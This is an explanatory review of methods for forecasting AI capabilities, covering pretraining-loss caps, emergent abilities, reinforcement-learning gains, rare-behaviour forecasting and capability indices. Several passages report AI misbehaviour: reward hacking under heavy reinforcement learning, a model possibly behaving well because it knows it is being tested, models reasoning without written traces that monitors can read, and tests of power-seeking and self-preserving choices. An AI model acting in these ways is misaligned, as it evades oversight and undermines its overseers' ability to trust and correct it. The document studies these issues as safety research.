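If Ivanov's result holds for the leading closed models, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if post-training and longer thinking become the only ways left to improve models. Companies would then put far more effort into both, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than it has been. Alternatively, post-training gains could run out without better pretrained models to build on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, lean towards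 the first possibility. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could deliberately inflate their losses. A model's loss usually drops near the end of pretraining as the developer lowers the learning rate. A company could change that last phase, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token, and report a higher loss without weakening the model it gets after reinforcement learning. Customers don't buy low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely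 capable. They think auditors would catch such crude tricks but might be unsure whether a new tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating.

Losses also differ between companies because they use different tokenizers, data and test text. We can't tell which model is better from a loss of 0.25 at Anthropic and one of 0.76 at OpenAI. Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. That would make the losses comparable, but the models would still have trained on different data, so equal losses wouldn't guarantee equal capabilities.

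Kaplan's last objection is about safety. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers never intended. Kaplan reports that among four Claude models given the same post-training, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan recognises, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

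Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after post-training. Larsen and colleagues want limits on algorithmic progress as well, because otherwise companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and then advance very quickly when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think Pachocki's proposal would do more good than harm, since the delay would be useful and developers could improve the standard later.

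### Which capability comes at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This seriously limits the graph's use for forecasting. The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics describes past results from models with a particular kind of post-training and a lot of time to reason. Another company's model with an equally good pretrained base might not produce the same results.

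Pretraining trends can predict some capabilities, as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores showed. Proving an open conjecture is different because earlier models had no success rate to extrapolate. The record so far supports using loss to predict that the next model will be stronger, but gives much less support for using it to predict which new capabilities that model will have.

Pachocki put a prediction on record by giving a range of 0.68 to 0.70, but to make it testable, OpenAI would have to define "transformative capability." It could name a set of research tasks, fix the post-training and thinking time, and give the probability that a model in that range will outperform human experts on those tasks. It should separately forecast when a model will reach the range. Then, if the capability came late, people could tell whether the loss had fallen more slowly than expected or a model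 had reached the range without gaining the capability.

Yudkowsky's objection matters less to someone who wants a limit now. Larsen and colleagues treat the missing link between loss and particular abilities as a problem of when to apply a limit, and they think current safety and security are poor enough to justify slowing down already. But a developer that wants to keep training until a specific danger is close would have to know the loss at which that danger begins.

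## Predicting a capability that current models do not show

Every method so far needs scores that change from one model to the next. If all current models score at chance, there is no trend to extend, and a model about to gain an ability scores the same as one that is far from it. Safety teams often face this problem, because they want to know about a dangerous ability before any model has it.

Researchers call it emergence when a score stays near chance over a range of scale and then rises. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. That may be too pessimistic if the smaller models are improving in ways the score doesn't measure.

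### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most sudden jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only when every step is right. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^n. For a task with ten steps:

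| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of no successes on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 34.9% | under 0.01% |

The success rate per step rises evenly, but the score on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A test with only 100 tasks makes the climb look even steeper, because the weakest models will often score zero.

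Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When every digit of a four- or five-digit answer had to be right, accuracy jumped with model size. When they instead scored the same answers by how many corrections each needed, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure.

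"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on the BIG-Bench collection of tasks. More than 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model's top choice is the right option. This helps forecasters because they can extrapolate the smooth trend beneath the jump in scores.

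### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that smoother scoring did not remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them throughout training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2.

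The team then rescored the two exam tests by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It can be misleading when accuracy is near chance. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. A model can therefore go from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less overconfident, without learning anything about the subject. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score improved before the turning point but was still no better than guessing.

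Snell and colleagues also saw jumps in the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic used in the mirage argument to search BIG-Bench for emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the statistic would fall below its threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

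Chance in training also produces some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, an ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to, and that the timing varied with the seed. For such a task, a forecaster can at best give the probability that the ability appears in a single training run. This probability rises with model size.

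Researchers who know which internal part an ability depends on can watch for that part during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and recorded when each one developed a component that attends to the previous token. The timing predicted when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns (rank correlation 0.977), typically about 15 percent of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, this signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the model from learning to continue patterns. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This approach is not yet much help with most of the capabilities that worry safety teams, because nobody knows the mechanisms behind them.

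The scoring explains many reported jumps in capability, but there is good evidence that others are real. A forecaster can't tell in advance which kind a new task will show, so the sensible first step is to use a finer measure and see whether a trend appears.

### Measuring success below one percent

The easiest way to do this is to give partial credit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained with 10^21 FLOP gets 50 percent of steps right on the ten-step task, and one trained with 10^22 gets 60 percent. If p is the fraction of steps right, −log p falls from 0.693 to 0.511, so the tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.737. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −log p will be 0.277 at 10^24 FLOP. That model would get 76 percent of steps right and complete 0.76^10, or about 6 percent, of whole tasks, compared with 0.1 and 0.6 percent for the two current models.

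Multiplying per-step success rates to predict success on a whole task is risky because mistakes are rarely independent. A model that gets every step right on half of a set of ten-step tasks, and half the steps right on the others, averages 75 percent per step. The formula predicts that it will complete 6 percent of the tasks, but it completes about 50 percent. It is safer to check the formula on an easier version of the task that current models sometimes complete.

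The probability a model gives to the correct answer is also easy to record, but it is less useful when a task has many correct answers. A programming problem may have thousands of working solutions, so the probability of one is weak evidence of how often the model will solve the problem.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the success rate directly with a method called PassUntil. The evaluator keeps sampling answers to a question until r of them pass the test. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. The team set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 samples. With r that small, the estimate for a single question can easily be off by a factor of two, so the method depends on averaging over many questions. If none of 100,000 samples passes, the success rate is probably below 0.003 percent.

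To extrapolate, they assumed that

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. This is the form OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores, with model size in place of compute. On a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N, it is a straight line. The team fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of models with 2.4 billion. They made one fit to the average score and another that treated each question separately. For questions that the small models never solved, the second fit used the loss on the correct answer to estimate the success rate.

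| Test | Actual | Fit to the average | Fit to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the top-row forecast in their abstract, which was off by 0.05 percent of the true value. The bottom-row forecast was off by 19 percent. Both are good for scores that an ordinary test would record as roughly zero, but the extrapolation was short, since the target had only 1.6 times the parameters of the largest fitted model and about 2.6 times the compute.

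PassUntil also revealed tasks that the formula can't predict. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success accelerated relative to the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that many steps can't explain the acceleration. If the steps improve at different rates, the slowest one increasingly holds back the whole task, so the curve should bend the other way. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data more closely, but it had more constants to adjust, so the closer fit is weak evidence for their explanation.

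Finer measurement would fail if a capability depended on a new mechanism of this kind, because the small models' successes would come from the old one. PassUntil also fails on multiple-choice tests, where models can pass by guessing, and on tasks without an automatic check. It becomes too expensive when each attempt takes hours, as is now the case for many AI agent tasks.

### Fine-tuning weak models to bring the jump forward

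Snell and colleagues found that models that score at chance on a task can still provide information if they are fine-tuned on it. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, meaning earlier in pretraining, than models given only a prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this turning point further towards weak models. The paper's "emergence law" describes how the turning point shifts with the amount of data, so a forecaster can use it to estimate the loss at which models will begin to improve with only a few examples in the prompt.

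The procedure has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints from one pretraining run and record the loss of each. Separate models of different sizes aren't necessary, because models with equal loss behaved alike in these experiments, even after fine-tuning.

2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training data, from the full set down to the smallest subset that still lifts some checkpoints above chance. This is often a few hundred examples.

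3. Fit one formula to all the scores:

   score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), where E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

L is the checkpoint's loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score at chance, and A is how fast the score rises once the loss falls below the turning point E(D). The constants k, α and C determine how the turning point changes with D. The fit should give more weight to small subsets, since they are closest to the case being forecast.

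4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate E(D). This is the loss at which a model should leave chance without fine-tuning.

5. Use a scaling law to find the compute or model size that will reach this loss.

If the fit gives k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.7, with natural logarithms, the turning point is a loss of 2.39 for 1,000 examples, 2.16 for 100 and 1.86 for 5. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.2 will perform above chance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples but not on 100. With five examples in the prompt, it will stay at chance, and a future model will have to reach a loss of 1.86 to beat chance.

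The forecast relies on a long extrapolation in D. Suppose the smallest useful subset has 200 examples. A curve with α = 2, k = 0.0082 and C = 2.0 stays within 0.006 of the first curve from 200 to 1,000 examples, but at five examples it gives 2.02 instead of 1.86. No realistic set of fine-tuning runs could distinguish the two curves. A forecaster should therefore report the range of turning points that fit the data, as Snell and colleagues did by drawing 100,000 samples of plausible constants.

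They tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true turning points. On all four benchmarks, the best estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Benchmark | Subject | Reach (multiple of compute) |
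|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 1.9 |

These results are encouraging, since ordinary curve fitting would have had no trend to extrapolate. But 0.1 is a generous standard for success, because a model of Chinchilla's size would need almost a hundred times more compute to lower its loss by that much. The forecasts were also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one attempt failed, although attempts with more checkpoints and with fewer both succeeded. Larger models had also already begun to solve all four benchmarks, so the test could not show how often the law predicts a jump that does not happen.

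The team also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent. They predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to score above chance once their loss fell about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model was that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

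The law needs training examples, which may not exist for a dangerous or entirely new ability. It can also fail when a task combines many skills, as most work by AI agents does, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may not improve all of those skills. A new architecture or training method could change the link between loss and ability. Even a correct forecast applies only to the pretrained model when it is prompted. If a developer applies reinforcement learning to that model, the ability may appear much earlier than the law predicts.

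### Predicting what reinforcement learning will bring out

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A group of 32 answers contains at least one right answer 97 percent of the time if the model's success rate is 10 percent, 28 percent if it is 1 percent, and 3 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The base model's pass@k, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, should therefore indicate how often training will have a right answer to reinforce.

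A forecaster can measure pass@k for several base models or checkpoints, give them all the same reinforcement learning, and plot the final scores against the starting pass@k. The forecaster then measures a new base model's pass@k and reads its predicted score off that curve. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) made such a plot in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, using checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally scored higher after reinforcement learning, both on GSM8K and on the harder MATH benchmark. One checkpoint from very early in pretraining solved only about 2 percent of GSM8K problems with one attempt, and an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed how close it was to the roughly 18 percent it reached after reinforcement learning.

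Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score. For example, repeating the same worked solutions many times raised the score before reinforcement learning but could lower the final score. Pass@k with a large k and the loss on unseen solutions predicted the final score much better, increasing the explained share of variation by up to 50 percentage points.

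Researchers disagree about whether a base model's pass@k also limits how well the model can score after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally, the final single-attempt score can't exceed the base model's pass@k at large k. Oh and colleagues' results fit this view. In 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, post-trained models gained less from repeated attempts, up to 128, than their base models did. On the simulated shop WebShop, the largest Gemma 4 base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts.

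But Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model and slightly lowered it when applied after training on worked solutions, so pass@32 is not a fixed ceiling. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why going far beyond the base model may still be impractical. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, a large improvement can require an exponential number of scored attempts in the worst case.

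The type of reward used in training can invalidate the forecast. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With a reward only for the exact words, a model that started at about 3.5 percent learned the task after a long period without progress, and a smaller one that started at 0.5 percent never did. With partial rewards for getting closer, reinforcement learning could teach a behaviour that the model had almost no chance of producing at first. A pass@k near zero is therefore reassuring only if developers have no good way to reward partial progress, and they often have one for tasks with known intermediate steps.

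The random seed and the training data also affect the outcome. Some of Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints improved greatly with one seed and hardly at all with another. The published results use the successful seeds, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH far more than making the model four times larger did. The experiments covered only mathematics and models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, so a developer of a much larger agent would have to build its own curve.

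### Rare behaviours in a model that already exists

Tests can miss a behaviour that a model is capable of because the behaviour is rare. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 may pass a test with 1,000 requests, then fail many times a day once it answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting such failures. The method estimates what the same model will do when it receives many more requests of the same kind, but does not predict what a later model will do.

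The evaluator first estimates, for each test query, the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones matter most, and they increase as the number of queries grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests how. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

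log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n predicts the score, and therefore the probability, for the worst of n queries.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 0.0001 percent probability of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01 percent probability. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by about two thirds. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. Someone who repeats that last query a few hundred times will almost certainly get the harmful answer, although the highest probability in the test was only about 0.01 percent.

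The main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team generated 100,000 queries for each substance and tested four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

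| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. But the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so the rest must include some very large misses. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. That is an advantage for safety work, where an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate.

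Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

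The method fails if real users' queries differ from the test queries, and attackers will deliberately send different ones once they learn what works. With only ten scores, a different sample of queries can also change the line considerably. The experiments reached at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model receives billions.

Later work addresses parts of this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed to measure p by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes the queries more realistic by running a new model on real user prompts before release. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, this predicted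 rates of misbehaviour after release much better than existing tests did. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, this method works less well for very rare events, so a developer would still need to extrapolate to those as Jones and colleagues do. Both approaches require the finished model. A developer that wants to know how often its next model will misbehave could measure the rare failures of several successive models and look for a trend, but a change in safety training between two of them could easily break that trend.

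## Predicting scores across different developers' models

Most forecasters don't have access to developers' training runs, so they rely on published benchmark scores. These scores have many gaps, because developers tested older models on benchmarks that are now too easy and test newer ones on benchmarks that didn't exist then. Forecasters therefore first need a way to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

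### One scale for models and benchmarks

The usual solution gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is the same S-shaped function as before, 1/(1 + e^−z). The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is sigmoid(0), or 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model one unit below it should score 27 percent.

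The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) with ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI's units are small, so a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score only 52 percent on WeirdML and 55 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 units on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If ARC-AGI scores rise quickly while WeirdML scores rise slowly, both may therefore reflect the same improvement in capability.

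### How overlapping tests connect old and new models

Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if a third model has been tested on a benchmark from each. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 50 percent, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. B also scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty one unit above B's capability, at 3. Model C, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73 percent, so its capability is 4. The formula then predicts that C would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark and A about 5 percent on the hard one.

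This example relies on a single connecting model, B. If leaked questions had raised B's score on the easy benchmark to 95 percent, the estimates for B, the hard benchmark and C would all have risen by almost a unit. Real fits reduce this risk by using many connecting models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

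The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The paper therefore gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

The fitted values explained an average of 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. Forecasts will usually do worse, because the fit had already used these scores. New benchmarks are a particular problem because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit may overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Forecasts that rely on an overestimate will predict that high scores will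 come later than they actually occur.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI continuously updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero, and adjusts for known errors in answer keys. It estimates that 40 percent of the problems in the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 were faulty, so it treats 60 percent as the highest possible score, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent becomes 63 percent. For each model and benchmark, it uses the best score across settings such as thinking effort. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the floor or ceiling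 are nearly useless for estimating a model's capability.

The current version also estimates uncertainty by computing a range of values consistent with the scores for each model, instead of one best value. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the interval extends almost three months of progress in either direction. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty equal to the model's capability, an error of up to 3 points would put the expected score between 35 and 65 percent. With WeirdML's slope, the range would be 44 to 56 percent.

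The formula converts a capability value into a forecast benchmark score. The value can come from the first few published scores if the model has just come out, but for a future model it has to come from a separate forecast of the index. For example, a model at 160 on the index should score about 76 percent on WeirdML and 96 percent on ARC-AGI.

*Epoch AI* explains that a model's index value can change when results for other models arrive, because Epoch refits all the values together. Someone who forecasts the index itself, for example by predicting that a model will reach 170, should save the benchmarks' current difficulties and slopes and use them to score the prediction. Otherwise a refit could make the forecast right or wrong without any change in the model.

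### Anthropic's version

In April, Anthropic (2026) introduced its own version of the index in the system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic added internal benchmarks that can measure models too capable for most public benchmarks, but outsiders can't check these additions.

The two indices give similar scores for older models. Anthropic's values for o3, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are all within 2 points of Epoch AI's. The gap is larger for newer models, with Claude Fable 5 scoring more than 7 points higher on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's internal test configurations and its different mix of benchmarks may both contribute to the gap. A trend that switches from one index to the other partway through would show half a year of false progress.

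### What a single number leaves out

The argument for using a single number is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The remaining differences between predicted and actual scores often vary by developer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The paper also describes an analysis of much of the same data that found a second factor besides general capability, called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

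Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity to show such differences. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software indices keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the relevant benchmarks alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

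These differences can reverse a forecast. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these values:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Imagine a new coding benchmark with a difficulty of 164 and a slope of 0.21. The general index gives a forecast of 60 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 50 percent for Fable 5.1, while the software index gives 50 percent for Astra and 65 percent for Fable. The software forecast is better here, but the models' index scores differ by only 2 or 3 points, which is about the usual uncertainty in the index, so either ranking could be wrong.

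The separate indices can reveal a sudden jump by one model, but not whether models improve faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cybersecurity trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity index needed 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contains almost none on that subject. A safety team that watched only the general index could easily have underestimated how well Mythos Preview would do in a hacking test.

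An index also can't measure what its benchmarks leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

The shared scale does not depend on any assumption about how models gain capability. Forecasting a future model requires linking its capability to something known in advance, such as its training compute or release date.

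In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for a link between compute and the published scores of 77 models, an approach they called observational scaling laws. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that preserve most of the differences between models. The first sum explained about 80 percent of the variation, and they kept the top three as measures of capability. Developers differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but models with the same capability did about equally well on harder tasks, whoever had built them. The team could therefore use weaker models to fit the relation between capability and a task score, then predict the scores of stronger models.

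This was much cheaper than training a series of small models of increasing size, but Apollo Research points out two drawbacks. The forecaster has to test some models from a new family on several benchmarks before predicting the rest. Forecasts based on compute within one family also don't account for better training methods in later families, so they tend to be too low.

### The best score a given amount of compute can buy

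Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently after post-training. A developer with a fixed budget may care less about the average of those scores than about what good post-training could achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, each for a different checkpoint. For each benchmark, they fitted a boundary that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed:

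boundary = y + L × sigmoid(a + b × log10(C))

C is the pretraining compute of the underlying model, and y, L, a and b are fitted constants. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. The curve estimates the 98th percentile of scores instead of the maximum so that a few outliers don't determine it.

They then tested whether the boundary holds for later models. They divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the boundary curve to models from one period, and calculated the share of models in the next period that stayed below it. The coverage error is that share minus 98 percent.

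| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 82.8% | mostly |
| BBH | logic and language puzzles | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult exam questions | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% | no, it kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | yes |

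On the four benchmarks marked "yes", the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points. Only 2 percent of models are supposed to score above the boundary, so an error of 2 points in the wrong direction means that twice as many did. Coverage also doesn't measure how far above the boundary they scored. Over all six benchmarks, the curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so compute helps, but less than the curve's low error might suggest.

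Three of the test's four periods last only three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models from two periods only within the range of compute that both shared. The result therefore supports forecasts about models from the next few months that use a familiar amount of compute. It is weaker evidence about next year's models or much larger ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though its estimates for different model families range from no change to fiftyfold. A sixfold annual fall is only about 1.6-fold per quarter, so it could be barely noticeable in a three-month test but still make a two-year forecast badly wrong.

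The boundary for mathematics, one of the subjects where post-training adds the most, moved visibly even over these short steps. Models with only pretraining scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. So a boundary fitted to old models seems most reliable where post-training can add little.

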